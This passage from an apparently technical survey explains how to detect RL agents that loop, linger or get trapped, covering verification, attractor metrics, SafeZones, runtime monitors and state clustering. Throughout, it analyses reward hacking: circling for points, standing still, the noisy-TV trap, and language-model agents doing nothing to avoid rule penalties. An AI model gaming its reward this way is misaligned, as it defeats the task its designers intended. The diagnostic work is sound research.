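Sampled rollouts can easily miss a loop that depends so closely on the readings. Amir and colleagues therefore used *network verification*, software that either finds an input meeting stated conditions or proves that none exists. They used it to search for collisions and infinite loops. Tests on a physical robot confirmed that policies flagged as poor behaved badly.

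A search for a two-step loop has to cover two successive decisions, and the search quickly gets harder as loops get longer. According to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026), the most mature tools check whether a policy picks an unsafe action in a given state but don't check what happens afterwards. The turning robot would pass such a check, because each turn is safe.

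### Traps in small grids

In a small enough environment, a researcher can compute every attractor. Dash (2026) did this in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* for agents trained to reach any chosen cell of a grid. The main experiment used an open 8×8 grid and 20 training runs differing only in random seed. The agent received a reward of 1 only for reaching the goal. After training, Dash switched off random exploration and tested every goal from every other starting cell, with a limit of 16 steps.

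The agents succeeded from 44 per cent of starts on average, but individual seeds ranged from 26 to 67 per cent. Since the agent acts differently for each goal, each trained network has 64 functional graphs, for a total of 1,280 across all networks. In about half of these graphs, at least half the cells led to a single wrong attractor, and more cells led there than to the goal. At least three quarters of the cells led to the goal in only a third of the graphs.

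Goals close together could have very different graphs. With one network, the agent reached the goal at (3,4) from every starting position. When Dash moved the goal to (4,3), the agent ended up in a cycle in the upper part of the grid from most starting positions.

The reported figures also show that the failed runs were trapped rather than slow. Excluding the goal's own cell, the share of cells from which the agent would eventually reach the goal almost exactly matches the share from which it did so within 16 steps, so longer episodes would have helped very little. The reward was exactly what the designer wanted, so these traps are bugs in the policy, although a faulty reward can also create loops.

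#### Checking the cells next to the goal

Dash's proposed shortcut, *local goal support*, looks only at the cells next to the goal. If $N(g)$ is the set of cells one step from goal $g$, and $f_g$ is the successor rule when the agent is heading for $g$, then

$$\text{LGS}(g) = \frac{\text{number of cells } s \in N(g) \text{ with } f_g(s) = g}{|N(g)|}$$

In the six-cell world, C and E are next to the goal, and the policy moves the agent into it only from E, so the support is 0.5. A support of zero guarantees failure, because the agent can enter the goal only from a neighbouring cell.

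Dash counted a goal as a failure if fewer than 25 per cent of starts reached it, and predicted failure wherever support was 0.5 or below. In the main experiment, 92.1 per cent of the goals this rule flagged did fail (its precision), and it flagged 92.9 per cent of the goals that failed (its recall). The published rates imply that it flagged 672 goals, of which about 619 were failures, and missed about 47 other failures.

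About 52 per cent of goals failed, so a rule that flagged everything would have had a precision of 0.52. Dash chose the 0.5 threshold as a good balance after scoring six thresholds on the same networks, which may slightly inflate the results. Flagging only goals with zero support gave perfect precision but found 17 per cent of failures. The 0.5 rule also worked reasonably well in four variations, including a 12×12 grid and a grid with a narrow passage. Across all five settings, precision ranged from 0.834 to 0.939 and recall from 0.865 to 0.933.

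Failures are missed because every cell next to the goal may step into it while cells further away lead somewhere else. In the main experiment, 34 goals had full support but were reached from fewer than 75 per cent of starts, with an average of 59 per cent. The 12×12 grid had 119 such goals, and in most of these cases the distant cells led to several separate attractors. False alarms can arise when a goal has only one entrance, because one is enough if the policy guides the agent to it from everywhere.

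The rule uses at most four of the policy's decisions, whereas the full graph uses one for every cell. With 64 cells, the full graph takes so little computation that there is little reason to use the rule instead. The rule would be more useful in a world too large to enumerate, but Dash's experiments don't include one.

### From cells to continuous states

A pendulum can be at any angle, so nobody can list all its states. In *Morse Graphs*, Vieira, Granados and colleagues (2022) divide the range of states into small cells. They simulate a short run from each corner of a cell and draw an arrow from that cell to every cell the system might reach. Several arrows can leave one cell because it contains many states.

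To cover the starting points between the corners, they surround each simulated endpoint with a ball of radius $Ld/2$, where $d$ is the diameter of a cell and $L$ is a limit on how much a short run can stretch the distance between two starting points. They then find groups of cells in which every cell can be reached from every other. If $L$ is large enough, every true loop lies in such a group, but some groups may contain no true loop because the arrows include transitions the system cannot make.

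The number of cells limits this method. With 64 divisions per variable, a pendulum described by its angle and speed needs 4,096 cells, while a system with eight variables needs about 280 trillion. *MORALS* (2023) applies the same steps in a *latent space*, a compressed description of the state with fewer variables. Another option is to sample some runs instead of covering every state.

### Final states and restarts

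Nasir and Zenati (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, look for traps by sampling. Their method has four steps:

1. Start many runs at random positions, stop them all after the same number of steps, and make a histogram $h$ of where they finish.
2. Find the highest point of the histogram inside the goal region, $h_{\text{goal}}$, and all the local peaks outside it. These outside peaks are called *spurious*.
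3. Discard any spurious peak lower than $\alpha h_{\text{goal}}$, where $\alpha$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. Add up the heights of the rest and divide by $h_{\text{goal}}$.
4. Start new runs from each remaining peak $p$ and measure the fraction $E(p)$ that reach the goal. Repeat the sum, but multiply each height by $1 - E(p)$.

Step 3 yields the *aggregated spurious attractor strength* (ASAS), and step 4 its *temporally aware* version (TASAS):

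$$\text{ASAS} = \frac{\sum_p h(p)}{h_{\text{goal}}}, \qquad \text{TASAS} = \frac{\sum_p h(p)\,(1 - E(p))}{h_{\text{goal}}}$$

Suppose the goal's peak contains 100 runs and two spurious peaks contain 60 and 30. The ASAS is 0.9. If every restart from the larger spurious peak reaches the goal and none from the smaller one does, the TASAS is 0.3. The larger peak was only a busy place on the way to the goal, where many runs happened to be when time ran out.

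The restarts made a large difference in a grid with a U-shaped obstacle, where the agent must first move away from the goal to get round the walls. After 1,200 training episodes the ASAS was 1.2258, so the spurious peaks together outweighed the goal's peak. The TASAS was only 0.0727, so peaks that did not lead to the goal made up about 6 per cent of the spurious total. At 750 episodes both scores had been 1.9835, because no restart had reached the goal. The agent evidently learned to get out of these places during the last 450 episodes, which could not have been seen from the ASAS alone.

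In this test, a restart counts as an escape only if the agent reaches the goal within a set number of steps. The test does not count it as an escape if the agent leaves one trap and falls into another, or if it reaches the goal too slowly. This is reasonable for finding failures, but a high TASAS therefore does not prove that the agent stays at the peak.

#### A strong attractor at the goal

In Pendulum, a standard control task, the agent must swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. Nasir and Zenati examined a policy whose final states, across all runs, formed one tight peak at the upright position, and both scores were zero. This is about as strong as an attractor can be, and it is the behaviour the designers wanted.

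The low scores depend on someone having marked the upright position as the goal. If an analyst had marked a position where no run finished, $h_{\text{goal}}$ would be zero, and Nasir and Zenati define the scores as infinite in that case. The same policy and histogram can therefore produce the best or worst possible score.

They also tried to prove that the pendulum would behave stably near the upright position. Their guarantee limits how far apart two nearby starts can be after 20 steps. It ensures a final separation below 0.05 only if the starts differ by less than $3 \times 10^{-8}$, which is far smaller than the error of any real sensor. The histogram is better evidence of stability here than the guarantee, although it covers only the starts they sampled.

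#### LunarLander and the missing six variables

In LunarLander, the agent fires engines to land a small craft on a pad. For one pretrained policy, the ASAS and the TASAS were both 3.9038. The combined height of the spurious peaks was almost four times that of the goal's peak, and the agent never reached the pad when restarted from them. Nasir and Zenati conclude that the policy is "demonstrably unsafe".

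That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The analysis varied only two of the craft's eight state variables, its horizontal and vertical position. It set the velocities, angle and leg contacts to zero, so every run began with an upright craft motionless in the air. In the ordinary game, the craft starts near the top of the screen with a random push, so the policy may have had little practice with many of the starts tested.

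The peaks are also harder to interpret than those in a grid. Two craft can finish at the same position with one hovering and the other falling fast, and a map of positions puts them in the same peak. Restarting a craft from that peak requires choosing the other six state values. If they are set to zero again, the restarted craft is in a different state from those that formed the peak. Nasir and Zenati do not report the obvious check, which is how often the policy lands from ordinary starts. Their result is a good reason to watch some rollouts, but it does not establish a fault.

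#### Where runs finish and where they spend time

A histogram of final states records only the last step of each run, whereas occupancy averages over every step. Suppose an agent wastes 900 steps in a corner and reaches the goal shortly before the run ends at step 1,000. The run appears in the histogram as a success, and the corner does not appear at all, but the corner has an occupancy of 90 per cent.

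Long loops can also go undetected. If 100 runs end on a loop of 50 cells, only two may end in each cell, and the threshold $\alpha$ could remove the whole loop.

Storing each full run would solve the first problem without extra simulation. The observer could then compare the final-state histogram with an occupancy map of the same runs. If a place is prominent only in the occupancy map, the agent lingers there but eventually leaves.

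### When chance can break a loop

If the policy or the environment is random, a state can have several possible successors, and the fixed policy defines a *Markov chain*, a table of probabilities $P(s,s')$ for moving from $s$ to $s'$. The counterpart of an attractor is a *recurrent class*, a set of states that can all reach one another and that the agent can never leave. In a finite chain, every run eventually enters a recurrent class, but runs from the same start may end in different classes. A basin is therefore described by the probability of reaching the class from each state, rather than by a set of states with a sharp border.

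Slight randomness can ensure that an agent eventually escapes a trap, yet still leave it stuck for most short tests. Suppose the agent in the six-cell world takes a random action in 1 per cent of its steps. It can now reach G from anywhere, so G is the only recurrent class and every run eventually succeeds. However, an agent moving back and forth between A and B can leave the loop only from B, by a random move right or down. It is in B half the time, and half of the random actions there take it out, so the chance of leaving is about 1 in 400 per step. In roughly 78 per cent of 100-step tests that start in the loop, the agent would not leave it.

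A more useful quantity is how fast the agent leaves a region. For a region $B$, let $\mu(s)$ be the share of its time inside $B$ that the agent spends in state $s$. The chance of leaving in one step is

$$q(B) = \sum_{s \in B} \mu(s) \sum_{s' \notin B} P(s, s')$$

and the average dwell time is about $1/q(B)$ steps. If $q(B)$ is small, the region is *nearly closed*. Whether it is a trap in practice also depends on the length of an episode, since a stay of 400 steps ruins a 100-step task but may hardly matter in a run of a million.

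Researchers can find nearly closed regions from recorded moves alone. *Option Discovery in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning using Spatio-Temporal Clustering* (Lakshminaravanan, Kumar and Krishnamurthy, 2016) estimates transition probabilities from sample trajectories and groups states that mostly lead to one another. Its aim is to discover useful skills, such as getting from one room to the next, and the regions it finds are often rooms with narrow doors. A nearly closed region may therefore reflect the layout of the world rather than a fault in the policy.

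### The smallest region that contains most runs

Escape probability can also describe an agent's normal territory. Cohen, Mansour and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Finding Safe Zones of Markov Decision Processes Policies*, define a *SafeZone* as a small set of states that contains most of a policy's trajectories from beginning to end. A trajectory $\tau$ escapes a set $F$ if even one of its states lies outside, so the escape probability is

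$$\Delta(F) = P(\tau \not\subseteq F)$$

The task is to find the smallest set of states that a run leaves with probability at most a chosen value $\rho$. Leaving that set then serves as an alarm. In one example, a robot arm assembles products and calls an operator only when a run leaves the usual states.

Choosing the most visited states can fail badly when the goal is to cover complete runs. Cohen and colleagues tested a policy on a 30×30 grid with a 10 per cent chance of drifting downwards at each step. When the set was limited to 60 cells, a greedy method based on visit probabilities picked disconnected cells that did not contain a single complete run. Their own algorithm chose cells from the same few trajectories, so it covered at least some runs. With 250 of the 900 cells, it covered more than 80 per cent of runs.

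Finding the best set is NP-hard, so no efficient method can solve every case unless P equals NP. This holds even when all the transition probabilities are known and each run has only two steps. The proof uses networks in which every node has $d$ neighbours. A walker that starts inside a set of $k$ nodes and takes two random steps stays inside with probability at most $((k-1)/d)^2$. The probability reaches this limit only if all $k$ nodes are directly linked to one another. A program that always found the best set could therefore find such fully linked groups, which is already known to be NP-hard.

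An approximate answer is much easier to get. The algorithm samples trajectories, and if one would add $n$ new states to the set, it accepts that trajectory with probability $1/n$. This favours trajectories that add few states. The algorithm stops when the estimated escape probability is close to $2\rho$. After several repetitions, the smallest set found is very likely to be only slightly more than twice the optimal size, with an escape probability only slightly above $2\rho$.

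A SafeZone is "safe" only in the sense that the agent usually stays inside it. If a boat ends up circling in a lagoon on 95 per cent of its runs, a SafeZone with $\rho = 0.05$ can include the lagoon, and the method would flag a rare run that finishes the race. Because the method detects departures from the agent's usual behaviour, it cannot detect a fault that is part of that behaviour.

### Catching a loop while the agent runs

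*The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) proposes a test that a robot can run as it moves, whereas the other methods examine a policy before or after use. The test looks for a *perseveration loop*, a short sequence of positions that repeats without bringing the robot closer to its goal. Howard's robot plans its route through a grid and was not trained by reinforcement learning, but the test uses only the robot's movements, so it could also monitor a trained agent.

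The test keeps a list of recent positions and raises an alarm when three conditions hold over a window of $H$ steps. The positions repeat with a period of at most three steps, for longer than a brief hesitation. The share of steps that return to recently visited cells is above a threshold. And progress towards the goal is below a small value $\epsilon$, where $d_t$ is the distance to the goal at step $t$:

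$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}(d_{t-1} - d_t) < \epsilon$$

The intermediate distances cancel, leaving $(d_0 - d_H)/H$. The condition therefore depends only on the distances at the start and end of the window, so moving closer and then back counts as no progress.

In Howard's example of such a loop, a robot always moves to the neighbouring cell with the lowest "fear" value. Cell A has a value of 0.1, and its lowest neighbour, B, has a value of 0.3. A is also B's lowest neighbour, so the robot moves back and forth between them forever. Howard suggests forbidding the robot from immediately undoing its last move, adding a small penalty for cells it has recently visited, and committing it to several steps outward once the alarm sounds.

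Requiring all three conditions avoids some false alarms. A robot taking a long detour round a wall may make no progress for a while, but its positions do not repeat. The robot that turned left and right forever would meet all three conditions, because it never changed position. But the limit of three steps excludes longer loops, and the progress condition needs a destination. The boat shuffling on one arrow repeats every two steps, but a circular track has no end point from which to measure the boat's distance.

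## Why faulty rewards make agents loop or linger

An agent can loop because training failed, as in Dash's grids, or because training succeeded and looping earns the most reward. In the second case, the reward and the layout of the environment are enough to predict the loop.

### When a loop is worth more than the finish

Suppose an agent can either circle a loop that pays $r$ points every $L$ steps, or go to a finish that pays a single bonus $B$ and ends the episode. The first lap's reward arrives after $L$ steps and is worth $r\gamma^L$, the second lap's is worth $r\gamma^{2L}$, and so on. Circling forever is therefore worth

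$$V_{\text{loop}} = r\gamma^L + r\gamma^{2L} + \dots = \frac{r\gamma^L}{1-\gamma^L}$$

If the finish is $T$ steps away, going straight there is worth $B\gamma^T$.

With 10 points per lap, 20 steps per lap, a bonus of 100 and $\gamma = 0.99$, circling forever is worth 44.9 points. The finish is worth 45.2 points from 79 steps away and 44.8 from 80, so the agent does better to keep circling if the finish is 80 or more steps away. It gains nothing by doing a few laps and then leaving, because it faces the same choice after each lap, and if one lap was worthwhile, another is too.

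This calculation also predicts where lingering should begin. If the agent has to travel $d$ steps to reach the loop, the loop's value is multiplied by $\gamma^d$. The agent should turn towards the loop wherever the finish is at least 80 steps further away than the loop. An observer can map those starting positions and compare them with the ones from which the trained agent actually ends up looping. A close match suggests that the reward explains the looping. If the agent also loops when it starts ten steps from the finish, the reward doesn't explain it, and the agent may never have learned the value of finishing.

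The break-even distance depends on the discount factor in a surprising way:

| Discount factor | Value of the loop | Looping pays if the finish is at least |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 1.4 | 41 steps away |
| 0.95 | 5.6 | 57 steps away |
| 0.99 | 45 | 80 steps away |
| 0.995 | 95 | 11 steps away |
| 0.999 | 495 | any distance away |

A short-sighted agent takes the small nearby reward because it gives little weight to a distant finish. A far-sighted agent may also keep looping, because it gives substantial weight to many future laps. With a discount factor of 0.999, those laps are together worth about 50 undiscounted laps, or nearly five times the bonus. Changing the discount factor is therefore an unreliable fix. Raising the bonus works, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ a finish 200 steps away would need a bonus of more than 335.

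A time limit can produce a mixture of the two behaviours. Suppose episodes last at most 1,000 steps, rewards are not discounted, and the finish is 150 steps away. An agent that circles for the whole episode earns 500 points. An agent that observes the time remaining can do 42 laps in 840 steps and then go to the finish, earning 520 points. Its rollout ends at the goal, although it spent about 85 per cent of its time on the loop.

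### Progress rewards and the circling bicycle

Designers often create such loops by accident when they add shaping rewards for progress towards a goal. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

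If the goal lies outside the circle, the bicycle's distance from it rises and falls by the circle's diameter on every lap. With a reward for each metre the bicycle moves closer to the goal, one lap would earn the reward for 40 to 100 metres of progress and leave the bicycle where it started.

Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), illustrate the problem with a short row of positions leading to a goal. The agent loses 1 point for each ordinary step and gains 100 for entering the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal, a step forwards earns 2 points and a step back loses 1. The agent then gains 1 point each time it goes forwards and back. Without discounting, it can earn more by repeating this forever than by entering the goal.

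#### Potential-based shaping

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that one form of added reward never causes this problem. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, which is usually higher nearer the goal. For a move from $s$ to $s'$, the added reward is

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Their theorem states that any policy that is optimal with the added reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa.

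The reason is that the added rewards cancel along a trajectory. The discounted total for the first two steps is

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)] = \gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of the middle state appears once with each sign and disappears. The same happens to every intermediate state in a longer run, so after $n$ steps

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t F(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

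If the potentials are bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1, the first term on the right shrinks to zero as the run continues. The total approaches $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. The added reward therefore changes every policy's return from that start by the same amount, so it can't change which policy is best. As Klassen points out, it also preserves the ranking of suboptimal policies.

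With $\gamma = 1$, the shaping rewards over $n$ steps sum to $\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$. A cycle ends in the state where it began, so its shaping rewards sum to zero. In Klassen's example, the potentials rise by 3 from one position to the next. A step forwards adds 3 points and a step back subtracts them, so going forwards and back loses 2 points overall. The equivalent fix for the bicycle is to subtract as much reward for each metre ridden away from the goal as the designer gives for each metre ridden towards it.

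With discounting, the shaping rewards around a cycle do not sum to zero, so someone reading a log could wrongly conclude that the agent benefits from waiting. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal in metres and $\gamma = 0.99$. An agent that stands still 100 metres away receives $0.99 \times (-100) + 100 = 1$ point at every step. But the discounted total from standing still forever is 100 points, the same as the agent would collect in shaping rewards by riding to the goal, so waiting gives it no advantage.

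The theorem has two limits that matter for diagnosis. If rollouts can end in states with different potentials, the leftover term $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$ can favour one ending over another, unless the potential is set to zero at every ending. Shaping that satisfies the theorem also preserves the ranking of policies, even a bad one, so it could not have fixed CoastRunners, where the game's own points favoured circling.

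#### Loops in published rewards

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) observes that the catastrophic loopholes in the literature often involve trajectories that loop in physical space, collecting some reward repeatedly without making long-term progress. Such loops are easy to see on a map, which is encouraging for anyone studying visit records. However, the loopholes that people noticed and published probably over-represent the conspicuous ones.

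Knox and colleagues also reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and found no such blatant loops. They suspect that trial and error had already removed them. All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward until the trained car behaved acceptably. Shaping rewards, which can cause loops, were still common, and 13 of the 19 publications clearly used them. None of the eight that Knox and colleagues examined in detail discussed potentials or any other guarantee that the shaping was harmless.

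They propose eight checks. Four of them identify definite faults in a reward:

- It includes shaping with no guarantee of safety.
- It ranks two trajectories in the opposite order from the one people agree on.
- It accepts more risk than people would.
- It encourages an undesirable pattern that trained agents have learned.

The other four are warnings: the reward omits something important, counts the same outcome twice, was developed by trial and error, or is for a task that its designers have not fully described.

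The check for learned loopholes works well with visit records. The observer takes a trajectory containing the suspicious behaviour, changes it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and compares the two returns. In the first example, an agent 150 steps from the finish earns 45 points by looping and 22 by going straight to the finish, so the worse behaviour earns about twice as much. If the corrected trajectory had earned more, the observer would have reason to suspect the training rather than the reward.

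### Penalties that make standing still pay

An agent may also linger because moving costs more than it earns. Kwiatkowski, Kalogeiton and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds*, measure the effort of simulated pedestrians with a standard formula for the energy a person uses per second and per kilogram of body mass:

$$E = e_s + e_w v^2$$

Here $v$ is the walking speed in metres per second, $e_s = 2.23$ is the energy used per second when standing, and $e_w = 1.26$ sets how much extra energy moving uses. The speed that uses the least energy per metre is $\sqrt{e_s/e_w}$, or about 1.33 metres per second. At that speed, walking uses exactly twice as much energy per second as standing.

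Suppose a designer penalises the pedestrian for using this energy until it reaches its goal, but gives no reward for arriving. Walking 20 metres takes 15 seconds and uses as much energy as standing for 30 seconds. If the episode lasts less than 30 seconds, the pedestrian scores better by never moving. The 2023 paper *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* derives this condition and shows that the problem disappears when the time limit is long enough for standing to use more energy than walking.

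Discounting can cause the same problem even with no time limit. With $\gamma = 0.99$, standing forever incurs the same total penalty as 100 undiscounted steps of standing. A pedestrian walking at the most economical speed incurs a smaller penalty only if it arrives within 68 steps. For a more distant goal, standing still gives a higher return than walking at that speed.

The 2023 paper tries penalising pedestrians that don't reach their goal, based on the energy they would have needed to finish the journey. One version estimates this energy using the most energy-efficient speed. Another uses the pedestrian's average speed towards the goal, which is negative if the pedestrian has moved away from it. The energy estimate is then negative too, so the penalty rewards the pedestrian for moving away from the goal.

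Faulty rewards can also encourage agents to stay in place. *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019) describes a competition to control a simulated person with a prosthetic leg. The original reward penalised not moving only slightly, and one team's agents learned to stand still. The team multiplied the penalty by eight, with a cap, so that standing still earned a slightly negative reward. The inspection robot in *Sight Over Site* (2025) could collect a reward for facing its target while staying in place, and its designers added a term to favour forward movement.

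Such repairs can themselves create a small incentive to loop. In *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026), a robot in a maze loses 0.5 points for touching a wall and gains 0.02 points for each step it moves forwards, so that it does not stand still to avoid collisions. Driving in circles would also earn this bonus, but with a discount factor of 0.99 the total would be worth about 2 points, compared with 100 for reaching the goal. A small penalty for turning makes circling worth even less, so the loop is unlikely to matter unless the robot has little chance of finding the goal.

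#### When stopping is a reasonable choice

A large penalty can keep an agent still even if the reward is correct. Suppose a car earns 100 points for arriving, loses 500 for crashing and earns nothing for staying parked. Without discounting, driving has a higher expected score than parking only if the car arrives safely on more than five trips in six. Early in training it may crash on half of them, so it scores higher on average by staying parked. It then gets no practice and never becomes safe enough to drive.

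Knox and colleagues respond to this objection to severe crash penalties by saying that designers could start from a better policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. A record of a car that never leaves its parking space therefore does not show that the penalty is too high, because the policy may be too poor to justify driving.

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, found a more extreme version of this problem in language-model agents trained to carry out tasks without breaking procedural rules. When they penalised rule-breaking but gave no reward for completing the task, success fell to zero with every random seed. They call this the *inaction trap*, because the easiest way to avoid every forbidden action is to do nothing. They recommend penalising specific bad actions rather than a lack of progress, and always keeping a reward for the result.

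In an experiment that followed this advice on a set of computer tasks, penalties did not make the agents passive. Harmful actions fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, while productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13. The small model used rarely completed the tasks under either reward, so the experiment is better evidence of how the penalties affected the agents' activity than of how they affected success.

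### Curiosity and the noisy television

Designers sometimes add a *curiosity bonus* to make an agent explore. A common version trains a second network to predict what the agent will see next, and rewards the agent in proportion to the network's error. The bonus shrinks as the network learns to predict a familiar place, which encourages the agent to move on. But a television showing random images never becomes predictable, so the agent can collect the bonus indefinitely by watching it. Researchers call this the *noisy-television problem*.

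The loop formula explains why the television attracts the agent. An ordinary loop gives a smaller bonus on each lap as the network learns it, but the television is a one-step loop whose bonus $r$ never falls. With $\gamma = 0.99$, watching it forever is worth $99r$. The bonuses do not cancel around the loop because the bonus is not a difference of potentials.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) did not see the problem in the games they tested for *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, so they built a three-dimensional maze to demonstrate it. The maze had nine rooms, and the agent started as far as possible from a goal worth 1 point. Agents trained on that reward alone never found the goal, but agents that also received a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random.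 Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal reliably if trained for long enough.

One type of curiosity bonus ignores anything the agent cannot influence, such as leaves moving in the wind. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), that protection fails in the noisy TV test when the agent can change the channel with a remote control, because its own actions then affect the random images.

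Burda and colleagues reported rewards but not the agents' positions. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, measured visits directly in a 30×30 grid. Each cell in the left half always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while each cell in the right half showed a new random pattern at every visit. The agents started just inside the random half and moved for 35,000 steps, with five runs per method.

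The agent that received its prediction error as a reward stopped visiting the left half within the first few thousand steps. An agent moving at random spent 42.6 per cent of its last 5,000 steps there. With Bhaskara and Wang's method, which subtracts an estimate of the error that learning cannot remove, the share was 70.9 per cent. These agents were still learning, so the figures show how the bonus affected visits during training, not how often a finished policy would visit the left half.

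Counting the trapped agent's grid positions shows that it never leaves one half of the world. Comparing screen images instead would show almost no revisits, so the agent would appear to explore very well.

The choice between images and positions also affected training. Bhaskara and Wang tested another novelty bonus in two versions, one based on the agent's position and the other on the image. The agent spent 52.8 per cent of its last 5,000 steps in the left half with the position version, but was drawn to the random half with the image version. Whidden's Pokémon agent stayed near animated scenery for the same reason.

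A long-standing remedy is to reward the reduction in prediction error rather than the error itself, since the network cannot learn to predict random images. In Bhaskara and Wang's grid, a simple version of this idea helped but still produced a less accurate prediction network than random movement did. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes a different way to measure learning progress, but still describes reliable exploration near such distractions as an open problem.

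### Reward hacks without a loop

An agent can exploit a reward without looping or lingering. Burda and colleagues note that if rewards are negative, an agent will try to end the episode as quickly as possible. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step, gains 50 points for reaching a goal 80 steps away, and can end the episode without further penalty by jumping off a cliff 3 steps away. Without discounting, it scores −30 points by walking to the goal and −3 by jumping. An agent that jumps visits a few states once each, so there are no long stays or repeat visits to detect.

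Knox and colleagues found a similar bias in published rewards for self-driving cars. They compared a car that stays parked with one that drives normally until it crashes halfway to its destination. Of the nine rewards they could evaluate, seven scored the crashing car higher. Its state visits would look like ordinary driving until the crash, whereas the parked car, which most people would prefer, would have the longest possible dwell time.

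An exploit can also be a single event in a long rollout. If a glitch gives 5,000 points once in 10,000 steps, the state where it happens has an occupancy of 0.01 per cent, and a search for the most visited states would miss it. But the score is a sum of state-action occupancies weighted by reward, so the observer can multiply each occupancy by its reward and rank the results. If the rest of the rollout gives 1,000 points, the glitch accounts for more than 80 per cent of the total and ranks first.

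That ranking would miss the agent that jumps off the cliff, because the jump earns no reward and only helps the agent avoid penalties. Short rollouts that end in the same place are a better clue. To catch both kinds of exploit, an observer needs to record the states the agent visits, the reward at each step, how long each rollout lasts and why it ends.

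## Clustering visited states and trajectories

Counting visits requires a state abstraction, which is a rule for deciding what counts as the same state. So far a person has always chosen this rule, for example by counting each grid square as one state or by shrinking a frame to a few hundred pixels. Such a rule is hard to write for an unfamiliar game, or for a network that treats two nearly identical screens as very different situations. A clustering algorithm can instead group states by similarity, and the observer then measures the agent's stays and returns for each group as if it were a single state.

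### The usual procedure

Most studies follow some version of these steps:

1. Run the trained policy and record its states, actions and rewards.
2. Describe each state as a list of numbers. Many studies use the activity of the policy network's last hidden layer, from which the network computes its output.
3. Reduce the list to fewer numbers, because distances become less informative when there are hundreds of them.
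4. Run a clustering algorithm, which gives every step of every rollout a label.
5. Compute the time the agent spends in each cluster and how often it moves from one cluster to another.
6. Watch examples from each cluster.

Hidden activity is useful because similar screens can call for different actions. *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016) gives an example from Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers. The submarine refills its air if it surfaces with a diver on board, but loses a life if it surfaces without one. Only a few pixels show whether it has a diver, so shrinking the frame could remove that difference, whereas a well-trained network should respond to it.

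The simplest tool for step 3 is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most and discards the rest. The best-known tool for step 4 is k-means. It starts with $k$ centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing.

Step 5 needs only the sequence of labels. Suppose a 20-step rollout has the labels AAAABBBCCBBBCCBBBCCC. The agent spends 20 per cent of its time in A, 45 per cent in B and 35 per cent in C. No stay lasts more than four steps, so a search for long stays would find nothing. But the agent moves from B to C three times and back twice, and never returns to A, so it may be in a loop. If the algorithm had merged B and C, this behaviour would have appeared as one stay of at least 16 steps.

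### Maps of three Atari agents

Zahavy and colleagues applied this approach to agents trained to play Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman. The agents were deep Q-networks, which estimate the future reward from each possible action and normally take the action with the highest estimate. The researchers recorded the activations of the 512 units in the last hidden layer for 120,000 game states and used PCA to reduce them to 50 numbers per state. They then applied t-SNE, which places points on a map so that close neighbours in the original data stay close together.

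They coloured each map by features such as the ball's position, the remaining oxygen or the time since the start of the game. Clicking on a point displayed its frame. They looked for weaknesses by eye, so the results depended on their knowledge of the games as well as on the maps.

In Breakout, the agent first dug a tunnel through the left side of the bricks and then kept the ball above them, where it scores quickly and safely. Three clusters covered the digging. They formed a nearly closed region that the agent left only after finishing the tunnel, so a long stay there was good play.

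Zahavy and colleagues found the fault when they coloured the map by time. The agent repeatedly returned to states with only a few bricks left, in which the ball bounced along a fixed path without hitting any of them. They concluded from these visits that the agent was stuck in a local optimum, meaning a way of playing that no small change would improve. They did not report how often this happened or how long the agent stayed in these states.

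Another Breakout cluster contained states in which a fault in the emulator let the ball through a tunnel that the agent had not finished. An odd cluster can therefore come from the environment as well as from the policy or the reward.

In Seaquest, the agent scored about 5,000 points, compared with about 100,000 for human experts. The map showed that it never visited the bottom third of the screen and never collected more than two divers, although the large bonus requires six. Searching for states where the agent spent a long time would have missed this, because the evidence was the states it never visited.

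The network's value estimates did not rise when a diver was available or on board, which helped to explain why the agent neglected divers. The agent also sometimes shot at divers as if they were enemies. Shooting an enemy earns an immediate reward, while the diver bonus arrives much later. Training also clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, which removed most of the bonus's extra value. This neglect therefore came partly from the proxy reward.

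Clipping had a similar effect in Pacman. A bonus box worth 100 points counted the same in training as a brick worth one point, and the network gave a lower value to states in which the box was visible. The agent collected the four bonus bricks in a regular order, and one cluster contained states in which it hid in the top-left corner from the ghosts. It is unclear from the map alone whether hiding was a sensible tactic or a way of wasting time.

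### From a map to stays and transitions

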